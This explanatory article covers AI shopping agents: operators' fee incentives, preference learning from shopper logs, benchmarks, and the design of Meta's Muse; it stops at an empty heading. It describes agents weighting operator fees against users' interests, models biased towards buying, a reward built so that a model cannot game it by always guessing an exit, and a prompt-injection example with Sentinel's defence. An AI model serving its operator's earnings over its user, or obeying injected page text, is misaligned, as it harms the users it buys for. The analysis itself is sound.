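# Personal AI agents that buy for their users: how they learn preferences and who gains from the purchases

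## What a shopping agent does and how its operator earns money

A shopping agent is an AI system that carries out some or all steps of a purchase for a person, from search to payment. Most run on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with tools for looking up products, filling a basket and sending a payment. By late 2026 Google, Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and Alibaba offered one in some form. The company that runs the agent and sets its instructions is its operator, and it often has interests besides the user's. It may take a fee from the seller, sell advertising, profit from the data or own the shop. A human assistant who took commissions from shops would have a similar conflict of interest, but a shopping agent can choose for millions of people at once, and they rarely see the products it passed over.

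### One purchase, step by step

A person might ask an agent to find a television for under $600. The request is the step the user controls most, but it usually leaves out relevant details, such as the size of the room or the games console that will plug into the set. The card network Visa (2026) built a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, to measure how well models handle such incomplete requests. It gave 22 models from 12 AI labs 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television or a laptop. The model had to find out the shopper's needs in conversation, learn enough to justify its decision, and buy nothing if nothing fitted. Models passed 57.2% of the attempts; the best passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that many agents misread what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask, so an agent can fail its user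 even when no seller's money influences the choice.

The agent also draws on a preference profile, the stored record of the user's tastes, habits and circumstances. The operator decides what goes into the profile, and the user decides how much to reveal. In a Visa poll, 49% of Japanese respondents said they share no personal data with AI assistants, according to FinWave Japan's *Visa調査、日本の回答者54％がAIによる購入の決済をVisaに任せられると回答* (2026). Bain's *Agentic AI in Retail*, a consultancy's brief for retailers, lists long purchase histories and customers' reasons for returning goods among the records that stores hold and other companies lack.

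Sellers have most influence during the search. A store can let agents read its catalogue or block them, and a manufacturer can rewrite its product descriptions to suit them. Bain cites research from Columbia and Yale in which agents gave heavy weight to review counts and average ratings, so sellers have a reason to try to raise both. The operator also influences the search, because it chooses which catalogues and search services the agent consults. These choices by stores and operators can exclude the best television before the agent ranks any options.

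The agent then ranks the products it found and picks one. The operator's instructions and any sponsorship influence the purchase most directly at this step, usually out of the user's sight. Some agents then prepare a basket and wait for the user's approval, while others may pay on their own within limits the user set earlier. Requiring approval works well for stopping purchases the user would dislike at a glance, but it does little to prevent the purchase of a second-best television, because the user sees the agent's pick and may never see the better one.

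Payment involves the card network and the store's checkout, and stores differ on how much of a purchase they let an agent handle. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes three retailers' approaches. The shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, the fashion group behind Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. When a shopper picks a Walmart item inside Google's Gemini assistant, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket and can suggest other items to add.

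If the television arrives and is too big, the store normally handles the return, though agents complicate this. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Bring Shoppers, but Merchants Must Close the Sale* (2026) reports that a Visa executive named service after the sale as an open question, along with identity, payment credentials and fraud control. If the store doesn't share news of the return, an agent from another company may continue to treat the television as a good choice.

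### Who runs the agent

A store-run agent, such as Sparky or Amazon's shopping assistant, recommends the goods of the retailer or marketplace that operates it. It can draw on data about the stock and the customer's past orders, but its operator has little reason to let it mention a rival's lower price. An outside agent, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, belongs to a company other than the store and can compare many stores if they give it access. Bain calls these agents "objective" (the quotation marks are Bain's). A company can offer both kinds of service. Amazon also has a feature that buys from other brands' websites for its customers.

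People can also run an agent themselves, with a model they choose, their own instructions and their own payment card. The user is then the operator, so no seller pays the operator. The agent still reads product pages written by sellers and search results that advertisers paid to appear in, and running it takes more technical skill than using a shop's chat window.

According to Bain, shoppers trust retailers' own agents three times as much as outside ones to complete a transaction, even though the retailer has the most obvious stake in the sale. Perhaps people asked about a transaction think about who will protect their card details and accept returns, rather than whose advice is impartial.

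### A fee that changes the choice

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, here the user, hands a decision to someone with interests of their own and cannot fully check how they made it. One formula captures the case of shopping. Let v be the user's net value from an item, meaning what it is worth to the user minus its price. Let f be what the operator earns if the agent picks that item, and let λ be the weight the agent gives to those earnings. The agent picks the item with the highest

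v + λf

The agent is loyal when λ is zero, meaning it picks what is best for its user regardless of what the operator would earn. If λ is one, it gives a dollar for the operator the same weight as a dollar for the user.

Suppose item A has a value to the user of v = $40 and earns the operator a fee of f = $2, while item B has v = $34 and f = $10. If the agent gives the fee a weight of λ, A scores 40 + 2λ and B scores 34 + 10λ, so the agent picks B when λ exceeds 0.75. Compared with buying A, the user then loses $6 and the operator gains $8. The operator could refund the $6 and still be $2 ahead, but nothing in the arrangement requires it to. If the fee comes out of a seller's revenue, the operator's $8 gain is not new wealth.

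The tipping point is the gap in value divided by the gap in fees. If B were worth $39 to the user instead of $34, the choice would flip at λ = 0.125. A small λ is therefore enough to decide between items of nearly equal value, where the user loses little each time and is least likely to notice. An equal fee on every item never changes their order, because the gap in fees is zero, but it can change whether the agent buys at all. Buying nothing scores zero, so an item that leaves the user $3 worse off but earns the operator $5 scores higher than buying nothing once λ passes 0.6.

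An operator can bias the agent's choice without setting λ explicitly, through the agent's instructions, its training or the catalogues it searches. The formula also assumes that the agent has an accurate estimate of v, and Visa's results suggest that it often does not. A poor estimate of v and a positive λ can lead the agent to choose the same wrong television. Telling the two causes apart requires observing many purchases while the fee changes and everything else stays the same.

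### What the operator earns

The operator's f depends on how it makes its money, and many operators combine several of the sources below.

| Source of income | What f is for an item | What pays the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Zero | Users who stay; searches that cost little to run |
| Transaction fee | A payment on the sale, usually from the seller | Completed sales, sellers that pay and, if the fee is a percentage, expensive items |
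| Sponsored placement | What a seller pays for a position or mention | Showing the item, whether or not it suits the user |
| Data | The worth of what the purchase reveals | Long conversations and detailed profiles |
| Sales of its own goods | The store's profit margin | Bigger baskets and high-margin products |

A subscription comes closest to making the agent loyal to the user, because the operator earns the same whichever item the user buys. But every extra search costs the operator money for computing and brings in no revenue, so the agent may stop at a decent television when two more searches would have found a better one.

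Sponsored placement is already spreading. Amazon runs advertisements in its assistant's chats, Google shows sponsored products in its AI-written search summaries, and OpenAI has tested advertising in ChatGPT. Bain recommends that retailers go further and consider sponsored agent recommendations, "agent influence fees" and charges for access to their data, because they could lose advertising revenue if shoppers stop visiting their sites. Roughly 65% of what advertisers spend on retailers' media in the US and Europe goes to the retailers' own sites, mostly for sponsored search results and listings. Bain also advises stores to make money from the questions that shoppers type. A question may be vaguer than a search keyword, but Bain reasons that a store can charge more for it if the store matches it to a likely sale. An agent's operator can therefore earn money from what a user discloses while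 shopping for a television, even if the agent chooses the right one.

Stores that sell their own goods report large gains from shopping assistants. Users of Walmart's assistant, Sparky, spend 35% more per order than the store's average customer, and Amazon's assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales in a year, about 2% of the company's total business, according to figures Wahba collects. The Walmart comparison may partly reflect who uses Sparky, since people with long shopping lists have more reason to ask for help. Neither figure measures whether customers were better off.

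In *AI深度赋能2026年“双十一* (张 and 阳, 2026), Liu Bo, the president of Alibaba's marketplace Tmall, said openly that AI was taking online retail from meeting demand to creating it. In his example, a keen hiker asks a chatbot about sore knees, the chatbot replies that the body may lack certain nutrients, and the hiker ends up making a purchase. In terms of the formula, the hiker began with the option of buying nothing, and the store earns only if the agent persuades them to buy.

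Some operators are spending heavily before the income arrives. *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026) reports that the Alibaba unit that includes its AI lab and consumer apps lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion in the September quarter of 2026, partly because of the computing costs of its Qwen assistant. A user who gets good free advice during such a period learns little about how the agent will choose once it has to cover its costs.

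### The first shopping bots

The 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, by MIT Media Lab computer scientist Pattie Maes, described software that learns its user's wishes. Her group's agents sorted email, scheduled meetings, filtered news and recommended entertainment. They learned by watching the user, taking corrections, studying examples the user supplied and consulting other users' agents. Each agent attached a level of confidence to its predictions, and the user set two confidence thresholds. The agent acted alone when its confidence was above the higher threshold, and made a suggestion and waited when it was between the two. Today's shopping agents involve a similar choice between asking for approval and paying within a limit.

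Price-comparison bots followed almost immediately. In 1995 Andersen Consulting launched BargainFinder, which looked up a music CD by title at a handful of online shops and listed their prices. A third of the shops blocked it because they did not want to compete on price alone, Robert Guttman, Alexandros Moukas and Maes reported in a 1998 survey of the field. About as many little-known shops asked to join. A later bot, Jango, avoided the blocks by sending each request from the customer's own browser. The dispute continues today, with Amazon blocking outside agents while it builds its own.

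### How many people use one

Stores still get a very small share of their visitors from AI assistants. Contentsquare, an analytics company, traced 0.2% of traffic across 99 billion online retail sessions to AI sources in the last quarter of 2025, as Chain Store Age reports. Bain put the share below 1% in 2026, although AI accounts for up to a quarter of the visits that some retailers get through links on other sites. This traffic is growing fast. On Cyber Monday 2026, the Monday after Thanksgiving, clicks from AI services to US retail sites were up 91% on the year before, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Those visits were also 72% more likely to end in a purchase than visits from elsewhere, compared with 17% more likely a year earlier. Some of that difference must come from timing, because a shopper who clicks through from an assistant has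 often already compared products.

Counting clicks also misses people who take the advice and then go to a shop they know. According to PYMNTS, some 61 million US consumers begin their shopping research with AI, but 59.7% of the latest AI-assisted purchases closed on Amazon's website. The advice does lead some shoppers to new retailers. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) reports that 45% of people who shop with AI had bought from a retailer they had never tried before. One operator, OpenAI, has most of this influence so far. Its ChatGPT accounts for 92.2% of the traffic that AI platforms refer, against 5% for Gemini, according to EMARKETER's *AI assistants are strong referral traffic drivers and paths to purchase*.

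Surveys of shoppers' intentions disagree widely. EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) cites a finding by the marketing firm Impact that 69% of US consumers planned to use AI in their 2026 holiday shopping. Bank of America found that 72% of Americans did not plan to, up from 49% in 2025, according to *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026). Wording probably explains part of the gap. Gifts are also a special case, because 37% of the people who meant to avoid AI felt it took away the personal side of giving. But Bank of America asked its question the same way in both years, so the rise in reluctance is harder to dismiss. The survey measured plans, though, and 54% of adults have already used AI for at least one shopping task, according to Wahba's report.

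Survey answers agree more closely on payment. *Is AI This Holiday Shopping Season's Secret Santa?* (Money Talks News, 2026) reports that 61% of US adults were comfortable letting AI compare prices and 54% letting it suggest gifts, but only 23% would trust it with the payment. The 23% comes from a Harris Poll survey of 2,065 US consumers, in which 61% would trust Visa to manage an agent's transactions (Bacudo, 2026, *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments*). Visa commissioned the survey and gains from that contrast, but the low figure for AI alone is consistent with what shoppers do. Agents placed about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). In Japan, 20% would trust AI to buy everyday goods for them, FinWave Japan reports.

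Chinese platforms have put assistants inside the apps where people already shop and pay. Alibaba connected Qwen to its marketplace Taobao before the Singles' Day sales of November 2026, and ByteDance added its Doubao chatbot to the mall in the video app Douyin. Chatbots accounted for about 5% of purchases on Douyin in October, and the retailer JD.com's assistant reached almost 80 million users, according to Radar Digital's *Singles’ Day 2026* (2026). The 5% figure comes from a small trade site and may include sales in which a chatbot only advised, so it can't be compared directly with the Black Friday count. *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026) reports that Qwen offers personal help in more than 20 areas, from shopping to travel, but gives no number of orders.

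## Training a model on the records of real shoppers

Even a loyal agent needs an estimate of v, the net value of each item to its user. No product page lists v, because two people can value the same television differently. The usual method is to infer it from people's past choices, and economists call a taste inferred this way a revealed preference. Online stores hold vast records of such choices. Since 2025, researchers have used some of these records to train language models to predict what a shopper will do next.

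### Inferring tastes from choices

The standard tool is the logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s and applied to people's choice of transport. It describes each option i by a list of features x_i, such as price and delivery time, and gives each feature a weight in a list β. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the option's score, β·x_i. The probability that the person picks option i is then

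P(i) = exp(β·x_i) / Σ exp(β·x_j)

where the sum covers every option j on offer. The option with the highest score is the most likely choice but not a certain one, because people also respond to things that the listed features leave out.

Suppose a shopper's weights are -0.05 per dollar and -0.4 per day of delivery. An item that costs $60 and arrives in one day scores -3.0 - 0.4 = -3.4. An item that costs $50 and arrives in four days scores -2.5 - 1.6 = -4.1. The gap is 0.7, so the shopper picks the faster item with probability 1 / (1 + exp(-0.7)), or about 67%. Dividing the delivery weight by the price weight gives 0.4 / 0.05 = 8, so a day saved is worth $8 to this shopper. Doubling both weights would leave the $8 unchanged but raise the probability to 80%, because larger weights mean the shopper acts on the same preferences more consistently.

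In practice, the researcher starts with the choices and looks for the weights that make them most probable. One kind of choice isn't enough to determine the weights. If the shopper took the faster item 67 times out of 100, weights of -0.02 per dollar and -0.3 per day would fit just as well as the earlier weights, but they would put the value of a day at $15. The researcher can distinguish the two pairs with a second comparison, in which the faster item costs $30 more instead of $10 more. The earlier weights predict that the shopper would take it 43% of the time, and the new weights predict 57%. Records from a store that always charges the same extra amount for faster delivery would not include this second comparison.

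The formula also has the well-known flaw of treating identical listings as separate options. If the store lists a second, identical copy of the slow item, the predicted share of the fast item falls from 67% to 50%, although a shopper who preferred fast delivery would have no reason to switch. Duplicate listings are common on large marketplaces, so a simple logit model can produce wrong estimates of shoppers' tastes there.

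A language model uses the same formula to choose its next word, but a neural network with billions of weights computes the scores. If the words describe a click on a web page, training the model on real clicks is the same exercise on a very large scale.

### What researchers recorded

*OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed public record. It recruited 84 frequent Amazon customers, who shopped as usual for four weeks with a browser plugin installed. The plugin logged clicks, scrolling and typing, and saved each page's code and a screenshot. After some actions, with a probability of 8%, a pop-up invited the shopper to explain what they had just done. Participants also answered a survey about their circumstances, shopping habits and personality, and some gave a 20-minute interview. In the end, 51 people contributed 692 shopping sessions and 604 written reasons.

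The plugin skipped the checkout page to protect privacy, so Wang and colleagues inferred purchases from clicks on buttons such as "buy now". The dataset covers actions, pages, reasons and profiles, but not whether the shopper kept the item or was happy with it.

Larger datasets contain less about each person. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) introduced ShopCART, a set of Amazon logs from 3,526 customers who had joined a test of a new feature and agreed to data collection. Only 4,432 of its 31,865 sessions ended in a purchase. Nobody asked these customers for their reasons, so the researchers had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a plausible reason for each action. A model trained on those reasons learns Claude's explanations of what real shoppers did, and those explanations may be wrong.

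*Large Language Models Empowered Personalized Web Agents* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents PersonalWAB, a benchmark that is closer to the work of a shopping agent. The benchmark has 1,000 user profiles, more than 40,000 past actions and over 9,000 instructions written to suit particular users. The agent has to search for products, recommend them or write a review for a given person. Cai and colleagues retrieve the relevant parts of the user's history, train the model on worked examples, and then train it further on pairs of better and worse responses. The benchmark scores finished tasks, so its results cannot be compared with the rates at which other systems predict a shopper's next click.

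### Imitation, then rewards

Training on these records usually starts with imitation. The model receives the current page and the session so far, and each round of training makes it slightly more likely to choose the action the shopper took. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model guesses the next action several times, a program scores each guess against the record, and training makes the guesses with above-average scores more likely.

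What a model learns depends on how its guesses are scored. In *Shop-R1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with three billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 176,949 steps from ShopCART. A guess earned 0.5 points for a readable format and 0.3 for the right type of action, such as clicking, searching or leaving the site. If it also closely matched the name of the button or the text of the search, it earned up to 1,000 points, in proportion to the similarity. Zhang and colleagues made this reward so large because a model can otherwise collect easy points by always guessing that the shopper will leave. The model also earned a small bonus for confidence in the reason it gave for each action.

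Shop-R1 had no profiles, so it learned the habits of an average customer. In *Customer-R1*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) added the profiles from OPeRA to the prompt and trained a model with seven billion parameters. Their program awarded points only for exact matches: 2,000 for the right search text, 1,000 for most clicks, 10 for choosing a product option such as a colour, and 1 for leaving. It deducted a point for a wrong click. In both systems the points reflect how hard an action is to predict. Leaving without buying therefore earned the fewest points, though that decision may matter most to the shopper's bank balance.

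The table shows how often each model predicted the person's next action exactly, including the right button or search text.

| System and data | No training on shoppers | Imitation only | Imitation and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop-R1 on ShopCART | 0.32% | 16.76% | 27.72% |
| Shop-R1 method on OPeRA | 6.41% | 20.23% | 38.44% |
| Customer-R1 on OPeRA | 7.32% | 35.14% | 39.58% |

Larger models without special training did better than these small ones, but not by enough to match the trained versions. Wang and colleagues tested four of them on OPeRA in 2025, and the best, GPT-4.1, reached about 22%. Two of the four never predicted that a shopper would leave, although 40 of the 902 recorded actions were exits. Wang and colleagues suggest that such models are biased towards completing the purchase. An agent with that bias and its own payment card could buy things its user would have decided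 against.

Most of Shop-R1's 27.72% came from predicting when shoppers would leave. The model predicted 82% of exits correctly but only about 7% of clicks and 8% of searches. Exits made up 512 of the 1,879 test cases, so a program that answered "leave" every time would have scored 27.2%. A version of Shop-R1 with only half a billion parameters also scored 27.72%, by predicting 97% of exits and very little else. Compared with imitation alone, rewards roughly doubled the larger model's success on searches, from 3.8% to 7.5%, but most of its overall gain came from predicting exits. Easy actions may also have supplied much of the score on OPeRA, where scrolling accounted for 36% of the test.

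Customer-R1's result is stronger evidence that a model can learn individual behaviour, because 87% of its test cases were clicks and the model had to name the right button. A version trained with rewards but without imitation did much worse, scoring 24.72% and never predicting an exit. But when Hou, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Customer-R1 themselves for *ShopMind*, it scored 27.82% on OPeRA instead of 39.58%. On ShopCART, their copy was very good at predicting sessions that ended without a purchase but predicted no purchases correctly.

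### Systems from 2026

ShopMind, which researchers at Peking University and Alibaba released in November 2026, adds a running estimate of what the shopper believes, is unsure about and intends to do. It proposes four next actions and simulates two steps after each. It then compares the results with the shopper's profile. If the choice is close, it takes the action that a second model rates as most typical of real customers. Hou and colleagues report that it matched 41.22% of next actions on OPeRA and 31.29% on ShopCART, while their copy of Shop-R1 matched 37.18% and 16.45%.

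ShopMind runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model than those trained in Shop-R1 and Customer-R1, so part of its lead may come from size. Its estimate of the shopper's state of mind also helps. On records from Alibaba's marketplace Taobao, the full system matched 53.58% of actions, compared with 13.27% without that estimate.

In *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026) question whether models should be trained to predict a shopper's next action. They note that real sessions are full of accidents, such as scrolling too far and then back. A model trained to copy every step learns these too, and it can match many single steps while browsing far more or far less than a real person would. The team therefore trains its system, RecVerse, with rewards for whole sessions. One part of the reward compares the numbers of clicks, additions to the basket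 and purchases with those in the real session. The other checks whether the model chose products from the same categories as the person did, and gives purchases more weight than clicks. The team also released 5,274 recorded sessions from 5,222 users, many more people than OPeRA covers but with only about one session each.

Exact matching is a harsh test, because two shoppers can buy the same kettle even if one reads the reviews first and the other starts with the photographs. A 41% match rate could therefore understate how well a model captures a shopper's tastes, or overstate it if the matched steps are ones that everybody takes.

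### Asking the user

An agent can also ask its user what they want. A question is worth asking if the answer could improve the purchase by enough to justify the bother. In the earlier example of the $60 and $50 items, the agent might think its user is equally likely to value each day saved at $8 or at $2. The fast item is $14 better for a user who values a day at $8, and the slow one is $4 better for a user who values it at $2. Compared with buying the slow item, buying the fast one without asking leaves the user $5 better off on average, while asking first leaves them $7 better off. The question is therefore worth $2, and a user who would pay more than that to avoid another message is better off not being asked.

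Asking users what they want works only if the agent thinks of the right question and the user knows the answer. Someone buying a first television may have no view on picture formats. People also tire of questions. They may say they care about durability and then buy the cheapest model.

A Visa test from November 2026 measured how well current models ask shoppers about their needs. The 22 models passed 57.2% of their attempts. According to *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026), the shopper was an AI agent with a list of needs, such as a 30-day return window or a television that works with a child's games console. It volunteered some of these and revealed the rest only when the model asked. Agents running Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse did best, at 82%, while a Claude agent reached 76% and an OpenAI agent 64%.

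Success was closely tied to asking questions. According to Visa, the five models that uncovered the most hidden needs passed 70.2% of the time, and the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. In 54% of the failed runs, or almost a quarter of all runs, the model still bought something. Some of those purchases may have suited the shopper, because Visa also failed a model that bought without first uncovering every need on the list. The models were also inconsistent. They attempted each task three times and passed all three attempts only 34.2% of the time, so a user whose agent bought well once has limited reason to expect the same next time.

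These figures are hard to apply to real shopping, partly because the simulated shopper may be easier to deal with than a person. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers for different kinds of users, cites a study that replaced the simulated users in an older benchmark with 451 people. The simulated users were wordier, more polite and more complete in their first request than the people were. If Visa's simulated shoppers were similar, conversations with real shoppers would go worse. Visa also has a commercial interest, because it sells payment services for AI agents. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents had used its technology to make live purchases at merchants across Europe. A test that shows agents as promising but unreliable suits a company that sells services to make their payments trustworthy, though that alone is no reason to doubt the scores.

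Other benchmarks cover parts of the problem that Visa left out. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) tests agents on mobile phones. A simulated user has the profile, and the agent sees only a log of past actions. The benchmark tests whether the agent can get the missing preferences from the user and whether it holds back after the user has turned down a suggestion.

### Putting a profile in the prompt

An operator can avoid asking the user most questions by giving the model a written preference profile. This is inexpensive and requires no training, and the user can read and correct the profile. Meta's Muse, for example, keeps a detailed memory of its user. The approach requires an accurate profile and a model that can identify which parts of it matter for each purchase.

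Models without special training have not reliably benefited from a shopper's profile. Wang and colleagues tested four such models on OPeRA. Adding the profile did not consistently improve predictions of the exact next action, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better without it, but the profile did help most of the models predict the general type of action. Before training, the small model behind Customer-R1 was also more accurate without a profile (10.20%) than with one (7.32%). After both stages of training, the profile raised its accuracy from 37.80% to 39.58%. The profile helped more with predicting whether a session would end in a purchase, raising the model's score from about 60 to 79 out of 100.

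When Wang and colleagues gave the trained Customer-R1 model the profiles of the wrong people, its accuracy fell to 28.94%, well below its accuracy with no profile. So a trained model relies heavily on the profile. A home user's agent could also have a wrong profile if two people share an account, or if it builds the profile from a year in which the user mostly bought gifts. With only 49 shoppers in the data, the model may also have used the profile partly to identify each shopper and match them to their habits, without learning how income or personality affects shopping.

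Several 2026 benchmarks test whether agents can build the profile themselves from a user's history. *AdaptArena* (2026) compares agents with no profile, with a profile that another model reconstructed from past sessions, and with a complete and correct profile. In another condition, the agent receives only the relevant preference, which separates failure to find a preference from failure to act on it. Agents in *Persona2Web* work on the live web and must use the user's history to interpret ambiguous requests. *APeB* (2026) gives the agent a history that mixes videos, livestreams and shopping, then has it choose between a few closely competing products. *PersonaTrail* (2026) concludes that extracting preferences from browsing history is still very difficult, although storing facts and preferences as separate memories helped.

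Shoppers can also supply their history themselves, instead of relying on the store or the agent's operator. In *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026), 15 people downloaded their own records from services including Amazon, Google and X, removed sensitive details and gave the rest to agents they ran themselves. Such a file can combine purchases and searches that no single company holds together. But it takes effort to assemble and contains only what each company chose to log.

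### Training a reward model for one person

The most ambitious route is to train a separate scoring model for each user. The user compares pairs of products, and training raises the score of the preferred one relative to the other. The usual method sets the probability of preferring a to b at 1 / (1 + exp(-(score of a - score of b))), which is the logit formula with two options. An agent could then search for the product that its user's model scores highest. ShopMind's second model learns from pairs in this way, but from many customers' actions rather than one person's.

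A model trained on one shopper's records needs far more comparisons than most people will ever supply. A household may buy groceries every week but a television only every few years, and what it would pay for faster delivery of nappies is a poor guide to what it would pay to get a television sooner. Developers can start from the average of many shoppers and adjust it as one person's choices come in. A user with unusual tastes then gets recommendations suited to the average shopper until the model has enough of that user's own choices.

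Searching for the highest score also tends to select products that the model overrates. Suppose 1,000 products are each worth $30 less to the user than they cost, and the model misjudges each one independently, with a typical error of $20 up or down. The most overrated product will look about $65 better than it is, so the agent will predict a gain of about $35 and buy something that leaves the user $30 worse off. Asking the user before paying helps, as does requiring a larger predicted gain when the search covers more products.

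### Why predicting a person differs from serving them

Most of the systems above are simulators, meant to behave as customers do so that a store can test a new page or train its recommendation software without experimenting on real people. Tang and colleagues note that an agent that carries out tasks should treat repeated comparison of the same products as a failure, while a simulator has to reproduce it. Similarly, a perfect simulator of someone who always overpays for printer ink because the cheaper brand is on the second page would overpay too.

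Impulse purchases are the clearest case in which choices are a poor guide to what a person wants. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan studied a related problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), using a mathematical model of people on media platforms. In the model, each user has an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever comes next, and a deliberate side, which weighs whether the time is well spent. The platform tries to make its users better off but observes only how long they stay, so it can end up with users who spend hours there and get very little out of it. A change to the content that increases time spent can either raise or lower users' welfare, and the record of time spent looks the same in both cases. Engagement can also climb steadily until users suddenly quit.

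Their model concerns media, but a shopping agent that learns only from purchases has the same problem. If someone buys ten late-night bargains and uses only three, the agent treats all ten as successes. Even if λ is zero in the formula from the previous section, the agent can still buy the wrong things, because it learned v from purchases the user regrets. An operator that earns a fee on each sale also has little reason to look for the error.

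Tastes also change. A student who would pay $2 to get an order a day sooner may pay $8 after starting a job, and a model fitted to both periods gives a figure in between that describes neither. Giving recent purchases more weight helps but leaves less data to learn from. ShopMind and RecVerse both update their profile of the shopper during a visit, but this does not account for changes over several years. A past purchase can also make a repeat more likely, as with coffee, or less likely, as with a television. Once an agent does the buying, the record also includes its own choices, so a purchase based on a mistaken idea about the user can look like evidence for that idea.

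The order of products on the store's page also distorts the record. Suppose a shopper is indifferent between two identical kettles, and being first on the page adds 0.7 to a product's score. The shopper will then pick the first kettle 67% of the time. If the store always lists its own brand first, a model that ignores position will treat this effect as a preference for the brand. If each extra dollar lowers a product's score by 0.05, an agent relying on that model would pay up to $14 more for the store's kettle, even though the shopper doesn't care which one they get. A sponsor that pays for the top position today could likewise shape what agents learn about people's tastes. Researchers can correct for this if the store shuffles the order for some visitors, or if the records include each product's position in enough different arrangements. OPeRA's page records show which elements were visible,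 so they provide some of the data needed for such a correction.

Better predictions of shoppers' behavior also help sellers. Hou and colleagues trained a separate model to infer a shopper's beliefs, doubts and intentions from clicks, and found that its output improved predictions of what Taobao customers would click on next. An agent that detects a customer's doubt about a coat's size could look up the measurements, but a store could use the same information to offer a discount before the customer finds out that the coat doesn't fit.

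An agent could instead be trained to follow a person's considered preferences, meaning what they would choose with the relevant facts and time to think. But there is a good case for sticking to revealed preferences. Purchases are better evidence than survey answers because shoppers have to spend money on what they choose, while people answering surveys often describe themselves as thriftier than they are. An agent that overrides its user's choices in the name of their better judgment may also be imposing its operator's idea of a good life, since a user who buys expensive chocolate every Friday, for example, may already have thought it through.

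Purchase logs alone cannot show which purchases a person would still approve of later. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Customer-R1's reward does not fully capture the user's satisfaction or effort. *Beyond Action Imitation* (2026) describes a simulator of people viewing advertisements that scores satisfaction separately from the click, but a language model produces that score. Evidence from users would be more convincing. An operator could record returns, ask a month later whether the person would buy the item again, and let users set limits in advance, such as a day's delay on anything over $100. Training on this evidence would still rely on what people say and do, but at a time when the offer is not in front of them.

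## Meta's Muse: an agent built on a detailed personal profile

The systems in the previous section learned about shoppers mainly from clicks. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, learns from its user's conversations, emails and messages, so it can infer what someone wants before they visit a shop. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns most of its income from advertising. It also plans to charge businesses when Muse buys from them, which gives the company a financial stake in the choices of an agent that has unusually detailed information about its users.

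By early October, Muse had about 4 million users and more than 5 million downloads, according to TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026). It had also reached first place in the US App Store. Meta offers Muse only to adults, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

### What Muse does with a request

People write to Muse in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. Meta's launch statement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), lists tasks such as booking travel, getting a bill lowered and selling a car for a better price. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and it makes unprompted suggestions. It can connect to email, calendars, financial accounts, health and fitness services and smart-home devices, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Users choose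 the connections and can, for example, let Muse read email but not send it.

Suppose a user saves a recipe video on Instagram and wants to cook the dish for friends. Muse turns the video into a grocery list and checks its stored information about the guests' diets. It then opens a browser, fills a basket and stops for approval. If the user agrees, Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link creates a card number for that one purchase, which works only at one merchant, for a set amount and a short time, according to *What is Meta Muse?* (2026), a blog post from eesel, a company that sells AI agents to businesses. Link also takes on some of the responsibility for protecting customers when an agent buys for them, by covering lost or damaged goods and offering free returns on eligible purchases.

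Some companies don't allow agents like Muse on their sites. Amazon blocks Muse from its store, and the restaurant-booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use such agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

### The computer it runs on

Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine (VM), software that behaves like a separate computer inside Meta's cloud. The VM holds the agent, its browser, its files about the user and the login details for connected services. Muse can use a password without seeing it, because another part of the VM stores it and fills it in.

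A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same VM and controls everything that leaves the VM. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. This guards against prompt injection, in which text on a web page tricks an agent into following a stranger's instructions. For example, a page of soup recipes could contain a hidden line telling Muse to send the user's bank statements to some address. According to eesel, a request that has touched private data loses any automatic permission. Sentinel's questions appear outside the chat, so Muse cannot fake the user's consent if it has been tricked.

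Meta offers up to $300,000 to people who find serious flaws. According to a report by the news site 404 Media, recounted in *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* (Wilkins, 2026), Meta's own engineers found one before launch that would have let Muse users break into a database behind the service, and staff hurried to fix it. A single anonymous Meta insider told the site that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable.

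Meta executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action start to approve without reading, so Muse can carry out some low-risk tasks using permission given earlier. It still asks before a purchase, but users may approve one without knowing about a cheaper shop that Muse didn't show them. The design mainly protects users from outsiders and Muse's mistakes, and gives them little protection if Meta's interests influence the choice of shop.

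### How Muse builds the profile

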